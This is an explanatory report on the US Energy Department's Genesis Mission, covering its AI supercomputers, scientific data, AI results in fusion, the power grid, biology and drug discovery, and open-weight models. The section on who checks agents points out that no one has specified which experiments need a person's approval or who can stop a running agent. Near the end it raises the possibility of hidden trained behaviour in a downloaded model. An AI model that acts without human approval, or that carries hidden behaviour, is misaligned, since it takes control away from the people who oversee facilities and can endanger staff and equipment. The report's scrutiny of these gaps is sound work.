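The platform has brought a real but modest improvement for the SYNAPS-I team. In Lee's article, Dylan McReynolds, a user who leads work on data platforms at the Advanced Light Source, said the team used to rely on an outside company to transfer files and can now do it through the platform. The team has also begun to use the platform's scheduler to start the computing jobs that turn X-ray measurements into images. McReynolds said the team could do all this before, but that common tools are easier to maintain and make it easier to share models with other facilities.

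McReynolds was looking forward to a service that would keep the team's models running on DOE supercomputers, so nobody would have to reload them for each new dataset. This may be the product that American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine* lists with the status "TBD".

### The machines

A simulation usually has to keep each number to about 16 digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The neural networks used in AI can learn with much less precise numbers, and a chip can process far more of those each second.

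Lux, the mission's first supercomputer, can reach 20 exaflops (20 billion billion operations a second) when training AI but only about 0.3 exaflops in simulations, according to OLCF, the computing centre that runs it at Oak Ridge. It is more than 60 times faster at the less precise arithmetic used to train AI, so the headline speed of an AI machine can't be compared directly with that of an older supercomputer. On 16 November Lux entered the Top500, a ranking based on precise arithmetic, in 14th place with 0.22 exaflops. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed 1 exaflop in 2022.

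The table lists the main machines that the DOE has linked to the mission or is adding alongside it. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | Size | Original or latest target | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | More than 4,000 GPUs | Early 2026 | Running |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Not stated | 2026 | Early test system delivered in March 2026 |
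| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 GPUs | 2026 | In development |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 GPUs | 2027 | In development |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Not stated | 2028 | Planned |

Lux seems to have arrived several months late. In October 2025 the Department of Energy promised it for early 2026, but AMD later expected funded projects to start using it in October 2026. It is also smaller than Gil's podcast interview suggested. Power Magazine's summary of the interview describes it as comparable to a machine at Argonne with about 10,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Lux has.

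The mission gets half of Lux's time, about 1.75 million node-hours a year, and paying users get the rest. Each node has eight GPUs. If the 297 projects shared the mission's half equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, or the equivalent of the whole machine for twelve hours. Many projects won't need Lux, and the DOE has other computers, including Aurora at Argonne. But a team that wanted to train a large model from scratch would need far more than an equal share.

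Doudna is a more general machine. In *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (Berkeley Lab, 2025), the Department of Energy named it after Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley biochemist and Nobel laureate. The announcement describes a design that combines simulation and AI with storage and networks fast enough to handle data from experiments as they run, which would suit a project like SYNAPS-I. Doudna will serve more than 11,000 researchers, and Berkeley Lab (2026) planned to use the early system to test its software before they arrive.

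Argonne is due to get the largest machine, Solstice. It will have 100,000 GPUs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, and Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* that it will use 200 megawatts. Gil said earlier DOE supercomputers used 30 to 50 megawatts. The smaller Equinox was due in 2026, but an undated Department of Energy page on Argonne's role describes both systems as "still in early stages of development". If the page is recent, Equinox will probably miss its date.

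Discovery, a larger machine for both simulation and AI, is scheduled to follow Lux at Oak Ridge in 2028, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* (2025). Los Alamos plans two more, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

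The DOE had announced all five machines in the table by the end of October 2025, before Trump signed the order. The Genesis Mission gave these existing projects a common purpose.

### Why the data is a problem

The DOE's laboratories have decades of measurements and simulations that could train AI models, but a researcher at another laboratory may be unable to find, understand or get permission to use them.

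The scattered data is part of the trouble. In his July interview, Monga said that the national laboratories and 28 user facilities, which are large instruments and computing centres open to outside scientists, already share a fast network. But they still require dozens of different login systems and interfaces. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*, Georgia Tourassi, who leads the American Science Cloud from Oak Ridge, spoke of cultural as well as technical barriers. This is plausible, since each laboratory has its own systems and ways of working.

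Data often has to be prepared as well as found. American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines "AI-ready" data as clean, validated and machine-readable, with enough metadata (the description that comes with the data) to train a model. A column of temperatures is of little use if nobody recorded the units, which sensor took the readings or whether it was faulty that day. A model can learn only from what is in the file, even if the scientist who ran the experiment remembers these details.

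Other data is restricted by law or for security. Lux, the mission's first supercomputer, can handle some export-controlled data, but OLCF hasn't yet added the stronger protections required for weapons-related data under stricter trade rules or for protected health information. Researchers working on the medical challenges added to the list in July, such as childhood cancer, therefore can't yet put protected patient records on Lux.

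*The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI* sets the goal of making the Department of Energy's data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The cloud now has a catalogue that lists where datasets are and how to get them. ModCon is adding "data cards", standard descriptions of what a dataset contains, who made it and how others may use it. The department says every dataset in the mission should have one, but its ModCon page does not give the number that do.

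A catalogue and a card help people find and judge data, but somebody still has to clean it. Under the plan described in the webinar, the science teams explain what the data in their field means, ModCon builds tools to validate it, and the American Science Cloud provides the catalogue. Explaining the data is likely to be the slowest part, because it depends on specialists who know the old experiments and have other work to do.

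### Who checks the agents?

ModCon has similar cards for models and agents. A model card explains how developers trained and tested a model and what its limits are. An agent card lists what an agent does, which tools it can use, what authentication it requires and what safety issues to consider. A scientist could use the card to decide whether to trust an agent with a task. But the DOE also wants other agents to use the cards to make that decision, so a person may not be involved.

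ModCon also promises independent evaluation of AI systems and measures of how uncertain their results are. Bremer's plan for the first version of the platform includes a cybersecurity review and a formal decision to accept the remaining risks. These precautions are sensible, but most happen before an agent starts work.

Neither Bremer's slides nor the DOE's page on ModCon specifies which experiments need a person's approval or who can stop a running agent. The laboratories' existing safety rules for their equipment presumably still apply. Approval will matter more if agents do start operating whole facilities in fiscal 2028, because a bad instruction to a furnace or particle accelerator can damage the equipment or hurt someone, while errors in a simulation only waste computing time.

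## Has AI shortened the path in fusion, the power grid, biology and drug discovery?

AI has made at least one slow step much faster in each of the four fields Gil named at MIT. Biology has gained the most so far, because AlphaFold's predictions can often replace months of laboratory measurement. In fusion, the power grid and drug discovery, AI has usually sped up a calculation or a search, but most of the waiting comes afterwards, when people build a reactor, put up a power line or follow patients for a year.

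### Fusion

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei, usually two kinds of hydrogen, join. In most designs the fuel has to be hotter than the centre of the sun, so no solid container can hold it. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental reactor, uses magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel, a plasma, in a ring. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, and in a large machine a sudden loss of control, called a disruption, can damage the walls. Researchers use AI to keep the plasma stable and to predict what it will do to the machine.

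One of the best recent tests of plasma control took place on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the end of a pulse, a risky moment when operators reduce the plasma current and several kinds of instability become more likely. The team combined physics equations with a neural network and trained the model on 311 earlier pulses, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter for a reactor. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to plan shutdowns that would still work if the model was somewhat wrong.

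When the team tried these plans on the real machine, the shutdowns improved by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also predicted the result of raising the current 20% above its earlier level, and the model still worked when they raised it. This is encouraging because researchers will at first have data from only a few pulses on a new reactor. But a 20% increase is small compared with the difference between TCV, whose pulses last a few seconds, and a power plant that has to run for months.

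*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment on the middle of the pulse. It tested an AI controller on DIII-D, a DOE-funded tokamak in San Diego. The controller estimated the risk of a tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic field holding the plasma, and adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low. Operators could not do this by hand because the warning comes only a fraction of a second before the instability.

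In reactor design, AI mostly saves computing time. One example is HEAT-ML, a surrogate model that Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced in August 2025. It predicts which parts of a tokamak's inner wall lie in the "shadow" of other parts and so escape the worst heat. HEAT-ML takes a few milliseconds to do a calculation that could previously take about 30 minutes. The developers trained it on roughly 1,000 simulations of just 15 tiles near the bottom of one tokamak, SPARC, so a team designing a different reactor would have to retrain it.

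AI can't speed up the building and testing of fusion machines as easily. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC in Massachusetts to show that a tokamak can release more energy than its plasma absorbs as heat. The company began construction in 2021 and has been aiming for first operation in 2027. ITER, a much larger international tokamak in France, is not due to run on full fusion fuel until 2039, according to the schedule its managers proposed in 2024. Even after such a machine works, a power plant will need a way to make tritium, the rarer of its two fuels, and walls that survive years of bombardment by neutrons. Engineers can use AI to choose promising wall materials, but they have to expose the materials to neutrons to find out how long they last.

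Gil told Axios that his target is commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. If a plant takes five years to license and build, that process has to start by the end of 2034 for the plant to open by the end of 2039. That leaves about eight years for SPARC or a rival to work, for engineers to solve the remaining problems and for investors to pay for a plant. A first plant in the 2030s seems possible on that schedule, but selling its electricity at a competitive price looks much harder because first plants of any kind tend to be expensive. The experiments on TCV and DIII-D make a reactor somewhat more likely to run well once it is built, but they provide little evidence about when that will happen.

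### The grid: what is a connection study?

Before a new power plant can connect to the transmission grid, engineers have to work out how it would affect the rest of the system. Berkeley Lab describes a series of impact studies that determine what new equipment the grid would need and who would pay for it. The engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid and calculate power flows for many levels of demand and many contingencies. If a line would overload, they look for an upgrade and run the cases again.

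The answer also depends on the other projects waiting to connect. If a large wind farm drops out of the queue, the line it was going to help pay for may no longer be worth building, and engineers may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it. Seel (2025) notes in *Queued Up* that the current process dates from 2003 and suited a system with fewer, larger plants.

The median project took well over three years to get from its request to a connection agreement in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's July 2026 summary of Berkeley Lab's figures. In the regions with data, it took more than five years to start operating. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement.

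Big users of electricity also have to wait for a grid connection. Hendrik Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist, said that connecting a data centre takes three to eight years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Young, 2026, *Brookhaven National Lab research could help data centers expand nationwide*). His team is building GridSearch, a tool to search the grid for places with room for a large new user. Yilu Liu, a power engineer at the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge who is working on something similar, told Young that she knew of no existing tool that lets people search the whole national grid this way.

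Not all of the delay comes from calculation. Gil told POWER Magazine that 80 to 90% of connection applications are deficient. If so, a fairly simple AI tool that finds missing or inconsistent information before a developer applies might save a lot of time.

### What does GridFM 2.0 promise?

In September, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026) announced a three-year, $14.2 million project to build the next generation of GridFM, with MIT among the partners. The Department of Energy calls the project GridFM 2.0. The project's goal is 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second.

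For comparison, MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states and Manitoba, checks around 10,000 contingencies every few minutes. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* puts that at well over a billion calculations a year. If the calculations are of the same kind, GridFM 2.0 would do in a day roughly what MISO now does in a year.

The project runs until 2029. For now, the best evidence on what to expect comes from GENCO, the current GridFM model, which Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) describe and test in detail in *GENCO*. IBM Research led the work, with partners including Brookhaven and Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility.

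GENCO competes with two ordinary methods. The accurate one, called AC power flow, starts with a guess at the voltages and checks every node, a point where lines, generators or users meet. At each node the method computes a mismatch:

mismatch = power generated − power used − power leaving along the lines

It then adjusts the voltages and repeats until the mismatches almost disappear. The quick method, called DC power flow, simplifies the equations so that the computer can solve them in one go. It doesn't calculate the size of the voltages or the reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid and helps to hold the voltages up. Planners therefore can't use it to check whether voltage would sag near a new data centre.

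GENCO is a neural network that imitates the accurate method's loop. It estimates the voltages, computes the power flows from known physics, measures the mismatch at each node and uses it to improve the next estimate. It repeats this a fixed number of times, so a hard case takes no longer than an easy one, but the mismatch may still be large when it stops.

The smallest version of GENCO was 28 to 29 times faster than the accurate method on grids with 2,000 and 10,000 nodes. On grids of up to 500 nodes, it was at best about twice as fast, and it was slower on the smallest of these. The comparisons are unusually fair because the team ran the accurate method on all 84 cores of a modern processor. Earlier studies often ran it on one core while the AI had a whole graphics chip. Another version of GENCO was up to 81 times faster at optimal power flow, a harder calculation that finds the cheapest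 way to run the generators.

GridFM's developers expected a speedup of 100 times. A speedup of 29 times would cut the 20 years of calculation in Gil's Texas example to about eight months instead of two, which would still be a big improvement. But the quick method, which leaves out voltage and reactive power, is about twice as fast as GENCO on large grids. GENCO's main advantage is that it includes both at a speed planners could previously get only by omitting them.

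### How accurate is it?

On average, GENCO's mismatches on large grids are about as big as the quick method's. The smallest version did slightly better on 2,000 nodes, but its error was about 1.6 times the quick method's on 10,000. A larger version, which the team trained on a 2,000-node model of Texas, did better. With ten components out of service, it got 84% of the nodes it was scored on to within 1% of the right power balance, against 69% for the quick method. It also identified overloaded lines well, though these were extremely rare in its training data. The best speeds come from the smallest version and this accuracy from a larger one, so one model may not provide both.

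Some predictions are also much worse than the average error would suggest. On a standard set of test problems, Puech and colleagues found that the worst errors of every AI model they tested, including GENCO, were often several times larger than the typical power at a node. They left the question of how often such errors occur to later work. The answer matters a great deal to planners, because one missed overload can be more important than thousands of correct predictions of safe flows.

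The team also tested GENCO on a real grid, the 1,200-node Hydro-Québec network. They trained it on synthetic data, then retrained it on 15,000 real snapshots from about a year of measurements, and tested it on another 1,702. The average mismatch was 3.36 megawatts, against 2.90 for the quick method. Brookhaven presents this under the heading "Proven on a real grid", which seems too strong for a result 16% worse than the quick method engineers already use. The result is still useful because GENCO also predicted the voltages, and its error was still falling as the team added real data.

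Brookhaven is more careful elsewhere in the same article, saying that GENCO is not ready to replace the established tools for running the grid. The developers recommend using GENCO for most scenarios, checking its answers for large mismatches or violated limits, and sending the suspicious cases to the accurate method. This approach is sensible, but it only works if the checks catch the important errors.

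Independent researchers have since looked for conditions in which grid models fail. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GENCO and two similar models from other teams, LUMINA and GridSFM, by changing the lines of familiar grids, raising the load and trying grids the models had never seen. Without retraining on the grid being tested, GENCO was worse than the quick method on every grid they tried, including one from its own training data. Puech and colleagues had already found this weakness on one test grid, but they also found that retraining GENCO on 1,000 solved examples from that grid was enough for it to beat the quick method.

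Retraining did not fix the problem with new lines. On a 118-node grid, the retrained GENCO's errors rose by up to 5.5 times when Jolotia and Pareek removed lines, and by up to 20 times when they added one. It still beat the quick method in all these cases. Training on more examples of the original grid didn't help much with the changed grid, where the error stopped falling after 10,000 examples.

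The authors offer a mathematical reason. In the simplified equations, a matrix B₀ describes how strongly the nodes of the original grid are connected. Adding a line gives

B₊ = B₀ + b·a·aᵀ

where b is a positive number for the strength of the line and the vector a marks its two ends. Removing a line subtracts a term of the same form. GENCO's training data includes grids with lines missing but none with extra lines. Every grid it saw was therefore connected at most as strongly as the original, apart from small random variations in the lines, and so is any average of those grids. A grid with a new line lies outside that range, so the model has to extrapolate.

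This failure matters because connecting a new plant or data centre often means adding lines. It also means adding load, and Jolotia and Pareek found that errors grew as load increased. At the highest load the 118-node grid could carry, the retrained GENCO's errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger than normal. That result is less worrying, because the limit was at least 2.45 times the normal load and no operator would plan to run so close to it.

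The GridSFM result shows why checking only the error in cost can be misleading. After one short line was added, the model's estimate of generation cost was still off by only 1.1%. But its plan would have required generators near the new line to exceed their reactive power limits by nearly five times their whole range.

GridFM 2.0 could still work. Its developers have three years and could train it on grids with added lines and much higher loads. But before relying on the billion scenarios, a utility would need to know how often the model misses an overload on a grid with new lines and new users, which the speed target doesn't measure.

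Even a perfect model would remove only part of the wait. The median project takes more than three years to get an agreement and more than five to start operating, so roughly two years would remain even if the agreement came immediately. Developers also need land, permits, customers, equipment and loans. Waits seem to be getting shorter, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that timelines shortened in the first half of the year. But regulators changed the rules in 2023 and many weak projects have since left the queue, so it is hard to credit AI with much of that improvement yet.

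### Biology

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and what the protein does depends heavily on that shape. Reading the order of the amino acids is now quick and cheap, but measuring the folded shape can take months or years. Researchers often have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, and some proteins do not crystallize.

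AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species and looks for amino acids that tend to change together, because these probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues with what it learned from known structures to predict where each atom should be. It also gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction.

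Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that then held about 170,000. AlphaFold's decisive test was the 2020 round of CASP, a competition biologists have run every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to what a good measurement would achieve.

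DeepMind and a European laboratory published the first 350,000 or so predictions in July 2021 and had published more than 200 million a year later, about 1,000 for every measured structure. The European laboratory estimated in 2022 that about 35% were as accurate as measurements and another 45% were good enough for many purposes. That 35% is more than 70 million structures, far more than biologists could have measured in any reasonable time.

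Gil uses AlphaFold as his model for the mission, which makes sense because the DOE also has decades of old data. But AlphaFold had two advantages that are hard to copy: a large, consistent public dataset and a test that gave a clear answer within months.

Other fields usually lack at least one of these. In power grids the test is clear, because the accurate method gives the right answer for a given model of the grid. But Puech and colleagues found only about 50 suitable grids in the main public library, and had to cut ten of them into 100 smaller pieces to get more variety. Utilities keep most real grid data private for security reasons. In fusion, the team at TCV had data from five pulses in the conditions that matter most, and there is no working fusion power plant to collect data from yet. Thomas Fuchs, head of AI at the drug company Eli Lilly, told R&D World that data is still a limiting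 factor in drug discovery, despite some huge collections.

AlphaFold's success is also limited to one step of biology, predicting protein structures. A predicted structure usually shows one likely shape, while many proteins move between several, and it doesn't show what the protein does in a living cell. Biologists still need experiments to learn that.

Researchers have since moved from predicting proteins to designing them. In June 2025, Chai Discovery reported a test of Chai-2, its AI model for designing antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to bind to viruses and other targets. Researchers usually find antibodies by immunizing animals or screening enormous collections. Chai's scientists tested up to 20 designs in the laboratory for each of 52 targets. For half of the targets, at least one design worked, and about 16% of all the designs bound to their target. The company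 tested its own product, but if the result holds up more widely, it will save a lot of screening. An antibody that binds to its target may still fail as a drug for many other reasons.

### Drug discovery

AI has mainly sped up the first part of drug development, in which chemists look for a molecule that acts on the disease and is safe enough to give to people. Doctors then test the molecule in patients, usually in three phases. Phase 1 mostly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients.

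Rentosertib is the best-known example. Insilico Medicine, a drug company that specializes in AI, used one system to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says that it went from the target to a molecule ready for the final safety tests before human trials in about 18 months, and that its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules in the process. Companies often need several years for this work.

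The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. The patients were randomly assigned to take a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

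A gain is remarkable because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of about 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo, so the two overlap a lot. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and some patients had to stop because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Insilico paid for the trial.

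A larger trial is needed to show whether rentosertib's benefit is real and lasts. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, a conventionally developed drug for the same disease, had 1,177 patients and at least 52 weeks of treatment. AI didn't shorten that year, and it wouldn't for rentosertib either, because doctors have to wait to see how the disease develops.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has stronger evidence behind it. Its designers combined AI with detailed simulations of how molecules attach to a protein, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. *Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibition With Zasocitinib (TAK-279) in Psoriasis* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) covers 259 patients who took one of four doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The disease improved by at least 75% in 68% of patients on the second-highest dose and in 6% of those on placebo. In December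 2025 the manufacturer, Takeda, announced that two phase 3 trials had also met their main goals.

Other candidates have failed, as drug candidates often do. Recursion, another company built around AI, used its system to identify an existing molecule, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. A trial with 62 patients found it safe and gave early hints of a benefit. Longer treatment did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

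Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, which is about average. Ten is a very small number, but the pattern makes sense. AI can learn from plenty of data about which molecules are likely to be toxic or badly absorbed. It has much less data on whether blocking a particular protein will help a patient, which is what phase 2 tests.

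The time saved at the start is still useful. If a company saves two years of a twelve-year process, patients get a successful drug two years sooner, and the company can try more molecules. A higher success rate in phase 2 would be worth more, because most candidates that enter it fail after years of work. There isn't yet enough evidence that AI raises that rate.

### Which gains are measured?

The table separates what researchers have measured from what they expect, and shows how each result relates to the Genesis Mission.

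| Field | Measured | Expected | Link to the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Better shutdowns on a small tokamak; one heat calculation cut from about 30 minutes to milliseconds | Commercial plants in the 2030s | Both results came first |
| Power grid | Accurate-style calculations 28 to 29 times faster on large grids, with some large errors | 1 billion scenarios a day; shorter waits to connect | GridFM came first; the mission funds the next version |
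| Biology | More than 200 million predicted protein structures, of varying quality | Similar leaps in fields with less data | AlphaFold came first |
| Drug discovery | Faster design of molecules; benefits in some trials | More drugs that succeed, and sooner | All the drugs came first |

Of the four fields, the grid is the most closely connected to the mission. IBM Research and its partners set out the plan for GridFM in late 2024, when Gil was still running IBM Research, and published GENCO in August 2026. The DOE supports the wider GridFM community, and Brookhaven says its GridSearch project advances the mission's goals, so the mission can be credited with some part in the current work. It had no part in the results described here for the other three fields.

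It is too early to fault the programme for that, because the DOE selected its projects so recently. A drug project that started this autumn would be making good progress if it had a molecule ready for patients by 2029.

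## Can laboratories and universities lead in AI with open models?

Laboratories and universities could lead in AI models for particular sciences, because they hold much of the data and know how to test the results. They are much less likely to lead in general-purpose models, where a few companies have far more computing power and staff. Open models make that gap matter less, since a laboratory can download and adapt one that is a few months behind the best. But in early December 2026 the strongest model it could download was Chinese, and the Genesis Mission does not seem to have released one of its own yet.

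### Gil's argument

At MIT, DiCristofaro reports, Gil argued that the laboratories and universities already have the scientific problems, expertise and instruments. He thinks they could advance the frontier themselves if they also had enough computing, the right methods, and the open models and shared datasets he called for. Markus Buehler, an MIT engineering professor who spoke on the summit's panel about AI for materials discovery, also supported openness.

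Gil is right about the instruments, since few companies would build a particle accelerator to get training data. But in many fields the main bottleneck is a lack of AI-ready data, not of computing power, according to people from universities and science philanthropies who met with the Department of Energy in February. More than 400 attended, and the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports their views anonymously. Some doubted that old records are worth digitizing, because they are often messy and biased, and would rather use autonomous laboratories to produce new data systematically. Gil would probably agree that data is important, since he called it "the heart of the equation" when he spoke to Congress, according to AIP.

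### What can a scientist do with an open model?

Suppose a fusion team wants a language model to interpret its control-room logs. With an open-weight model, the team can leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them on its own computers. In one common method, each large table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two long, thin tables. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. If B and A are 16 numbers wide, they contain 256,000 between them, or 0.4% as many, so training them is fairly cheap.

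The team still needs enough memory for the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Some companies let customers retrain a closed model through an online service, but the company then receives the logs and keeps the new weights.

Scientists can also record what happens inside an open-weight model as it makes a prediction, then change part of the network and see whether the prediction changes. This might reveal, for example, that a model predicts a material's strength partly from which laboratory measured it. With a closed model, they can usually only compare inputs and outputs.

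An open-weight model also makes it easier to repeat a result years later, because a company can change or retire a closed model at any time. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives this as one reason for open weights, since the department's laboratories may need to keep a specific version for years. To repeat a result, they would also have to keep the software and settings.

Karthik Duraisamy, a University of Michigan engineer who attended the February meeting, put the case more strongly in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*. He wrote that if American science depends on closed models, reproducibility, explainability and validation become "structurally impossible". This seems too strong for validation. If a closed model proposes an alloy, another laboratory can make and test it without using the model. His argument works better when the model's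 output is itself the evidence, such as when it sorts a million cell images that nobody checks by hand.

A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. A chemist could then search the data to check whether a seemingly new catalyst came from an old paper, or whether test questions were already in the training set. With enough computing power, researchers could also retrain the model without some of the data to see how that data affected it.

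Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

### Who makes the best models?

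American companies make the strongest models, but the strongest open ones are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, a month after Gil's talk.

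These figures cover only models the public can use, so the true gap may be larger. Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that open models had been four months behind on average since January. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a range of two to five months.

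The gap is wider on some less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. A laboratory that wants an open model to interpret unusual instruments should therefore test it on those instruments before assuming it is only three months behind.

For most research, a delay of three to six months is tolerable. A project that lasts three years can switch models several times. Open models are also often much cheaper. In one test of web-page design, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

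The reliance on China is harder to accept for a programme that the president justified as part of a race for technological dominance. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters (essentially, weights) that American organisations released between January and July were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones. The only American originals it names are Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Trinity Large, from the small company Arcee AI.

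Running a Chinese model on a laboratory's own computers does not by itself send data to China. But researchers can't easily rule out hidden behaviour from its training, which could be dangerous in software that helps to run a reactor.

### How much computing do public laboratories have?

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's AI computing. The private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because companies' capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the public sector's by 1.8. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States as a whole has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, compared with 15% for China.

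By May 2026 the world had AI computing equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if each of the 100,000 chips in Solstice, the mission's largest planned machine, equals three H100s, Solstice would equal 1.5% of that total. It isn't due until 2027, and companies will have built larger data centres by then. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

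But a laboratory doesn't need anything like the world's total to train one good model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model it released in January 2026. The mission's Lux supercomputer can do up to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in AI training. If it achieves 30% of that in practice, the training would take

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.3 × 2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 970,000 seconds

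or about 11 days on the whole machine. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch's much less certain estimate, GPT-5 took 11 times as much computing, which would occupy Lux for about four months.

The 11 days cover only one successful run. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments, failed runs and further training. Still, the mission could probably train a model of that class if it gave the job priority over other projects. The model would be good by the standards of January 2026, and the mission would have to keep spending to stay no more than a few months behind.

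University researchers have a more basic problem, which is getting access to the machines. Participants at the February meeting said applying for time on a DOE supercomputer takes too long and requires too detailed a plan for exploratory work, so a method may be out of date before a team can try it. They proposed quickly granted credits for early experiments, a fast route to larger machines if the results are good, and full allocations only for proven work. These changes could help many researchers long before Solstice arrives.

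### Which open scientific models already exist?

Public bodies and non-profits have already built some good open models for science. One of the most ambitious is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, built with Nvidia and several universities and released in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Arc trained the model to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, using about 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Arc reported that it could tell harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. Researchers can download the training data and code as well as the weights.

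Smaller models can be useful too. In August 2025 NASA and IBM released Surya, an open model of the sun with only 366 million parameters. They trained it on nine years of images from a NASA satellite and reported a 16% improvement in classifying solar flares. A university could run a model of that size on a single chip.

The public sector has also funded work on open language models. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, publishes the data and code for its Olmo models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million, about half from each, to build fully open models for science.

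The Genesis Mission's own effort began later, on 7 August, when the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative. Its first model will be Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), which Arcee is developing with the DOE's laboratories. GS1 will learn from realistic "workbenches" that contain the code, data, logs and partial results of a research project, including the failures. A workbench might contain an old simulation program and several runs that disagree. The model would have to decide which result to trust and what to run next, then write a report that another researcher can check.

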